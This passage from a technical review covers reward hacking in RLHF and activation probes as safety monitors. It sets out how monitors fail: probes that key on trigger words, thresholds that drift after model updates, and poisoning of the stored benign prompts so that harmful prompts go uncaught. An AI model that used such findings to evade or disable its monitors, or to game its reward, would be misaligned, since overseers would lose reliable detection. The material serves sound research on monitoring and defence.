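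By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They searched for extreme scores in open reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. Gold scores nevertheless fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so the independence condition probably fails in practice. The rare feature is an example of this failure, because the reward model overrates exactly the worse outputs.

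### Penalties for uncertainty

Several methods implement pessimism by training an ensemble of reward models and lowering the score where the models disagree. Some use the average score minus a multiple of the variance, and others use the lowest score.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one principle. They treat the reward of an output as a probability distribution P and imagine an adversary who replaces it with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from P. The worst case is

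−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over P. If P is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², this equals m − s²/(2β). As β grows, it approaches the mean. As β falls to zero, it approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble.

For the output with the rare feature, m = 1 and s² = 0.91. The penalty lowers the reward to 0.55 at β = 1, where the policy hardly optimises, and to −3.5 at β = 0.1, where it optimises hard. For the ordinary output, the penalty is only 0.002 even at β = 0.1.

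The coefficient 1/(2β) depends on a simplifying choice. Hahami and colleagues set the policy's temperature equal to the strength of the penalty on the adversary, though the two are different quantities. They also show that a Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives m + s²/(2β), which would raise the score of the rare output to 5.5 at β = 0.1. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't imply pessimism, which comes from the decision to guard against the worst case.

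The Gaussian formula can also penalise too heavily. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it −1. At β = 1 the exact penalised reward is 0.18 and the Gaussian formula gives 0.24. At β = 0.1 the exact value is −0.84, but the formula gives −2.96, far below the ensemble's lowest score of −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, though with five members the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%. Their paper has no experiments, but it cites earlier tests in which ensembles reduced reward hacking. The members of those ensembles still shared some mistakes, which a penalty based on disagreement can't catch.

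*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into a single reward model instead and reports less overoptimisation than with strong baselines.

### A test on best-of-N selection

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) need only one reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical answers, then use its prediction error on a new answer as a penalty. This error tends to be large for unusual answers, which the reward model is most likely to misjudge.

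Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated N answers per question, with N up to 512, and one was selected by the reward model's score, by the penalty alone, or by both together. The penalty network was trained only on answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the best N and then for N = 512.

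| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the collapse. But the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer, beat the reward model on all three tests and beat the combination on two. On GSM8K the reward model added only 0.8 points at N = 512. The experiment therefore shows that a weak reward model does harm, but it is weaker evidence of how much a penalty would help a good one. In an example that Yu and colleagues analyse, the reward model preferred a long wrong answer that ignored the required format, so part of the gain may come from favouring answers in the expected format.

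The penalty gave 74.9% at N = 512 when it was based on predicting a random network's features, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features at the same mixing weight. A larger predictor halved the prediction error but did slightly worse at selection, probably because it also predicted unusual answers well.

An earlier method, by Audrey Huang and colleagues in 2025, limits how far the distribution of selected answers can move from the base model's. Yu and colleagues report that it stopped accuracy from falling as N grew but rarely beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

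Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem for linear rewards and Gaussian outputs. It assumes that the learned reward is correct along some directions and wrong along all the others, which don't affect the true reward. If the error varies as much across outputs as the true reward does, plain best-of-N achieves 1/√2, or 71%, of the possible gain for every N. Pessimism's loss doesn't grow with N, so it eventually does better. Plain best-of-N never gets worse as N rises in this setting, so the theorem doesn't explain the fall from 17.3% to 1.7%.

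### Bonuses for uncertainty

A pessimistic policy avoids unfamiliar outputs, so the good ones among them go undiscovered. If developers can collect new comparisons during training, they can add the uncertainty to the reward as a bonus instead of subtracting it, which steers data collection towards unfamiliar outputs.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a pair of answers the bonus

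c √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), with V = λI + Σψₛψₛᵀ,

where ψ is the difference between the two answers' features and the sum runs over past comparisons. This is the ridge uncertainty formula in another notation. The features come from the last layer of a frozen language model, and a simple formula updates V⁻¹ after every comparison. In the two-feature example, ten more labelled outputs with the rare feature would lower the standard deviation of such outputs' scores from 0.95 to 0.30, enough to expose a wrong weight of 0.2.

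Zhang and colleagues prove that the bonus bounds the error in the estimated reward gap if the true reward is linear in the features and c is large enough. As in the error bound for linear rewards, c must be very large if the gaps between answers can be large. In practice they instead choose c to keep the typical bonus steady from round to round, so the proven bound doesn't apply to the method they test. They report that this method consistently beat strong baselines.

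Their regret analysis also assumes that each round's comparisons vary along every direction of the feature space. The bonus is meant to create that variety, but a policy that already answers in one style may not produce it.

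## Linear and closed-form heads on frozen network features

Zhang and colleagues based their exploration bonus on features from a frozen language model. Freezing the network restores the fixed-feature assumption, so the ridge theorems apply almost as written. They cover the final linear fit, called the head, but not the network that supplies its inputs. Developers of safety monitors already use frozen features when they fit probes to a model's activations.

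### What the fit guarantees

An engineer builds such a monitor in five steps:

1. Freeze the network and choose a layer.
2. Run each labelled text through the network and record the activations at that layer, either at the last token (the word pieces that the model processes) or averaged over all of them.
3. Rescale each activation to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the training texts.
4. Fit a ridge regression to labels of +1 and −1, or a logistic regression with a penalty.
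5. Set a threshold using separate benign texts, for instance at the score that 1% of them reach.

Each loss gives a single best head in step 4, and ridge also gives a formula for it. If the labelled examples are independent draws from one source, the theorems bound how much worse the head does on new examples from that source than the best linear function of the activations. They don't bound the error of that best function. If the activations don't encode whether a request is harmful, more labels don't help, as in the transfer calculation of Tahir and colleagues.

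A ridge head is also easy to update with new data. Its weights depend on the data only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, which are sums over examples. An engineer who stores these sums can add the contribution of a new batch, solve again, and get the same result as fitting all the data at once.

Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *CIFNet*, use this property to add new classes to an image classifier on a frozen network. They replace each label of 0 or 1 with the score at which a logistic function outputs almost 0 or almost 1, and weight each example by the function's slope there. The slope is the same at both scores, so this is ordinary ridge regression with labels such as ±4.6. They report accuracy competitive with classifiers trained by gradient descent, using up to 20 times less energy. But the weights of old classes stay fixed, and each new class is fitted against a small buffer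 of stored examples, so the final classifier isn't the ridge fit to all the data. The method also depends on the frozen features suiting every class added later.

The stability bound can be useless for real probes even though its conditions nearly hold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) fits penalised logistic probes to 3,200 prompts, with 4,096 activations per prompt for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The penalty corresponds to 2λn of at most 1,000, and κ² is at least 4,096, so the bound on β is at least 4.1. This is well above the loss of 0.69 for a probe that gives every prompt a probability of 50%.

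A held-out test set gives a much better guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate measured on m fresh examples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the true rate. For 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 3 percentage points. This requires only that the classifier is fixed before the test and that the examples come from the source on which it will be used, conditions a neural network can meet as well as a ridge head.

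### Separate data for the features and the head

The guarantee for the head holds only if the examples used to fit it had no influence on the features. The argument has three steps:

1. Train the network on dataset A, which produces some feature map.
2. Collect dataset B independently of A. Once A is fixed, the feature map is an ordinary fixed function, so the features and labels in B are independent draws from one source.
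3. Every theorem for fixed features now applies to the head fitted on B. This is true whatever A was, so it is true overall.

If some labelled examples belong to both datasets, step 2 fails, because the feature map already depends on their labels. With this overlap, picking the feature from 10,000 random ones gave a leave-one-out error of 0.86 when the true error was 1.16. Refitting the head on 100 fresh examples brings both errors to about 1.01 on average, so the leave-one-out error no longer makes the worthless feature look useful.

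Choosing a layer by held-out error also weakens the held-out guarantee. Shire and Kim tried eight penalties at every second layer, which makes 136 combinations for Mistral. If an engineer chose among 136 probes by their error rates on 800 held-out prompts, the margin in the guarantee would grow from 4.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Testing the chosen probe once on a third set of examples avoids this increase.

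Overlap between fine-tuning and evaluation data is hard to remove. Before Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral on a dataset of conversations about harmlessness, they removed 7,598 examples whose prompts matched their probe data word for word. The remaining conversations still contained evaluation prompts in other user turns, so Shire and Kim marked the results as exposed.

### Linear probes as safety monitors

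In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception by a language model, using contrasting examples of honest and deceptive responses. According to Shire and Kim, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.998 on one model, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen control response. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the controls, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive responses on one dataset.

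These are strong results, but a 1% false-positive rate is high for a deployed monitor. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, then in a million responses the probe would catch about 96 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

Developers reduce false alarms by sending flagged cases to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange between user and model. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model fine-tuned as a classifier.

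The probe has to work while the model is still writing. At token t it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·ψ_t + b)),

where ψ_t lists the activations at that token, sometimes from several layers. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. The average of linear scores equals the linear score of the averaged activations, so the smoothed probe is still a linear head.

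The labels fit the theory less well because each exchange has a single label. The start of a harmful exchange may be harmless, so the label is systematically wrong for the early tokens. Cunningham and colleagues use a weighted loss that concentrates on the tokens most relevant to the label. They found both the smoothing and the weighting crucial to performance.

On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. The false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, because that figure includes any correct flags. The system used an eighth as much compute as a two-stage version without probes. The first stage of that version was a language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Eliminating the first stage's compute would therefore cut the total by a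 factor of about 4.3, so the rest of the saving must come from a second stage that uses less compute.

No statistical theorem covers the detection rate, because attackers choose their inputs to defeat the system. The evidence comes from more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

Kramár and colleagues evaluated their probes for Gemini on six kinds of error. Their validation data covered only two of these, false alarms on short harmless prompts and missed attacks in short prompts. Ordinary long inputs appeared only in the test set. A threshold chosen on the validation data therefore had to work for four kinds of error that the data did not measure.

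*False Sense of Security* (2025) concludes that probes mostly learn trigger words and the way instructions are phrased. Probes on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored between 94.2% and 99.7% on data like their training data, depending on the layer, but only 24.0% to 38.4% on data from other sources. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The high scores may well be valid for the training source, since a head can rely on any feature that predicts the label there.

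### Kernel machines on activations

Kernel methods offer a non-linear probe with an exact solution at each step. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) fitted recursive feature machines, which alternate between fitting a kernel predictor and updating the kernel, to the activations at every layer of a language model. From each layer they extracted the directions that most affected the prediction, then fitted a second predictor to the projections of each text's activations onto these directions across all layers.

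The table compares their detectors on two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. AgentHarm and ToxicChat test detection of harmful and toxic content, and TruthGen tests detection of untruthful responses. The score is F1, which is high only if the detector finds most positive cases and most of its flags are correct.

| Detector | AgentHarm, 8B | AgentHarm, 70B | ToxicChat, 8B | ToxicChat, 70B | TruthGen, 8B | TruthGen, 70B |
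|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, best layer | 0.783 | 0.669 | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.887 | 0.907 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.564 | 0.731 | 0.609 | 0.683 | 0.872 | 0.907 |
| Feature machine, best layer | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.566 | 0.686 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.687 | 0.754 | 0.884 | 0.906 |
| Feature machine, all layers | 0.689 | 0.833 | 0.722 | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.898 |

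The feature machine does much better than linear regression on AgentHarm when each detector uses one layer, but it does worse on ToxicChat. Combining the layers with plain linear regression closes most of the AgentHarm gap. On TruthGen, the choice of method makes little difference. Beaglehole and colleagues report that the best detector always included a feature machine on the two smaller models they tested, but so did four of the eight regression-based detectors they compared.

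GPT-4o, a larger model prompted to do the same job, scored 0.127 on AgentHarm, 0.544 on ToxicChat and 0.899 on TruthGen. A classifier fine-tuned specifically for ToxicChat scored 0.772 there, slightly better than any of the probes.

Beaglehole and colleagues describe their formula as kernel ridge regression, but as printed it has no penalty term, and without a penalty the stability bound is infinite. The scores in the table come from separate test examples, so they don't depend on that bound.

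### Linear against non-linear probes

*Beyond Linear Probes* compares probes that detect harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset. Its main proposal is a polynomial in the activations, trained one degree at a time. Lower-degree terms stay frozen as each new degree is trained, so the original linear probe remains available as the version that needs the least compute. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The MLP is a small neural network, and the validation set is a random fifth of the original training data.

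| Monitored model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Degree-5 polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 97.37 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial adds between 0.04 and 1.35 points to the linear probe's test score. With about 1,700 test prompts, the sampling error of a single score is roughly a point, so these gains are small. But on some models, accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for particular categories of harmful prompt.

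The drop of about 10 points from validation to test is much larger than any difference between probes. The validation set has about 17,000 prompts, so neither chance nor the choice of settings could produce a drop that large. The test set must differ from the training data in some way, and guarantees that assume both come from the same source do not cover that difference.

Some non-linear probes keep the ridge guarantees. A polynomial of degree 2 is linear in its coefficients, so ridge regression can solve for them exactly, with the products of activations as extra features. Gemma 3's 5,376 activations give about 14.5 million such products. To avoid a separate weight for each product, the polynomials in *Beyond Linear Probes* use a low-rank form with 344,128 weights per degree. This form multiplies unknown weights together, so its loss is not convex and may have several minima.

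*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives an example where a linear probe isn't enough. A monitor must flag two kinds of mistake, complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. It has one score for the risk of the prompt and another for refusal in the response, and the label depends on whether the two match, so neither score is enough alone. A linear head on the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, while a head that could multiply them reached 0.976. An engineer who expects such an interaction can add the product as a fixed feature and fit a ridge head as before.

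Too much flexibility can also hurt performance. Lee and Kondor trained heads on 60 linear-probe scores to detect whether a verb agrees with its subject. For the largest language model they tried, a linear head reached an AUROC of 0.755, a full quadratic with 1,891 coefficients reached 0.872, and a much simpler quadratic reached 0.955. The full quadratic scored almost perfectly on its training data, which suggests overfitting.

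### When the network changes

All of these guarantees assume that the activations at the time of use come from the same network as the training activations. Even a change in the serving software can slightly break this assumption, because rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the hardware processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports training 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three language models and comparing their classifications across such settings.

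When the probes used activations from the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When they used activations from generated text, 2.8% changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to generate different words. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and in 0.12% to 0.15% of cases where it hadn't. To reproduce a ridge head exactly, an auditor needs the same number format and batch size that the original engineer used.

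Fine-tuning has much larger effects. For the benchmark in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan trained linear probes on two language models, froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. Some updates only quantised the model (stored its weights with fewer bits). Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, starting from either the original model or a quantised one (QLoRA).

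| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The damage also depended on the task. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in 8% for probes trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The cases aren't independent, because they come from two models and reuse the same test prompts, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent cases.

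New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information usually survived the update. A theorem by Lee and Kondor may explain why. If two networks give the same output scores for every input, and the inputs and outputs are varied enough, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map and possibly a shift. Any linear probe on one network can then be matched by a linear probe on the other that gives exactly the same scores. The theorem is only a guide here, because a fine-tuned model doesn't behave identically to the original and earlier layers needn't follow this rule.

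A ridge refit won't give exactly that equivalent probe, because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations. If an update doubles a feature whose eigenvalue was 0.01, the eigenvalue becomes 0.04, and ridge with λ = 0.1 keeps 29% of the feature's weight instead of 9%. Rescaling every activation to variance 1 removes this effect when an update only rescales individual activations, but not when it mixes them.

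### Ranking and error rates at a fixed threshold

The AUROC measures only ranking, whereas a deployed monitor decides at a threshold. Suppose benign prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful prompts a mean of 3, both with standard deviation 1, and the threshold flags 1% of benign prompts. The monitor then catches 75% of harmful prompts, and the AUROC is 0.98. If an update raises every score by 1, the AUROC doesn't change, but the monitor now flags 9% of benign prompts. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, the monitor flags almost no benign prompts but catches only 37% of harmful ones.

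Shire and Kim found both kinds of failure in public language models. They trained each probe before an update, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the updated model. The table shows five of their 18 main cases.

| Update | False positives multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
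| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last post-training step | 0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the data. False positives at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and no probe met Duan's criteria for being out of date.

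Eight of the ten large increases were in updates that mostly turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. Later updates to models that were already instruction-tuned did less damage, but Shire and Kim also changed the format of the prompts between the two groups, so the kind of update may not be the reason.

Shire and Kim's AUROC results look much better than Duan's. The two studies used different updates, tasks and token positions. The penalty may matter too, since Shire and Kim's largest fall in AUROC at any layer was 0.106 with their tuned penalty and 0.157 with a standard setting whose penalty was several hundred times weaker.

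### Repairing the threshold

An engineer can restore the false-positive rate without new labels by running the stored benign prompts through the updated model and choosing the threshold again. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tested this, the average rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

This repair has a guarantee. Suppose the engineer sets the threshold at the k-th highest score among n stored benign prompts, and future benign prompts come from the same source. If no two scores are equal, a new benign prompt reaches the threshold with probability k/(n + 1), averaged over possible sets of stored prompts. With n = 1,000 and k = 10 this is 1.0%, and for 95% of such sets the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With n = 5,000 and k = 50 the range narrows to between about 0.7% and 1.3%. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for any classifier,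 including a neural network.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed attacks. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%. The repair also fails if someone tampers with the stored prompts. Planting ten prompts with very high scores among the 1,000 stored pushes a 1% threshold above every genuine benign score. In Shire and Kim's test, the monitor then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

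Another repair in Duan's benchmark fits a linear map from the updated activations back to the original ones, using unlabelled prompts run through both models. Judged by AUROC, the map repaired all 111 cases that needed it. When Shire and Kim fitted such a map by ridge regression, the false-positive rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Shrinkage is a plausible cause, since ridge pulls the mapped activations towards their average, which changes the spread of the scores. A map that only rotates and reflects the activations did better, but the rate was still off in 13 of 27 cases.

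Damage to a probe is easier to detect than to repair. Shire and Kim compared the mean and spread of the stored benign scores before and after each update. Across the layers of their base-model updates, this check flagged 92% of the damaged probes and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of the damaged ones. The check can miss deliberate changes, so the engineer should also keep a private set of labelled harmful prompts. Training a model against its own monitor can also remove the signal the monitor depends on.

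### Moving a probe to another model

Some probes trained on one model still work on another. Lee and Kondor trained 11 linear probes on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and transferred them to other models, including Mistral 7B, without any labels for the new model. Their method keeps only the directions in the activations that affect at least one of the probes. It then fits a ridge regression between the two models' activations along these directions, using texts that both models processed.

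| Probe | AUROC on Qwen | AUROC after transfer to Mistral | Control with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

Sentiment transfers almost perfectly, and jailbreak detection loses most of its value. Transfers to other Qwen models were usually better.

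Restricting the map to the probes' directions is meant to reveal when the probes don't cover a new concept. A probe for privacy violations, which wasn't in the set, reached 0.677 on Mistral with the restricted map and 0.929 with a map of all the activations. Lee and Kondor treat the higher score as a hidden risk, because nothing in the unlabelled data showed that the transfer would work. But the probe did work with the full map, so restricting the map also loses some useful monitors.

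These scores measure only ranking, so an engineer who transfers a probe would still have to set its threshold using benign prompts run through the new model.
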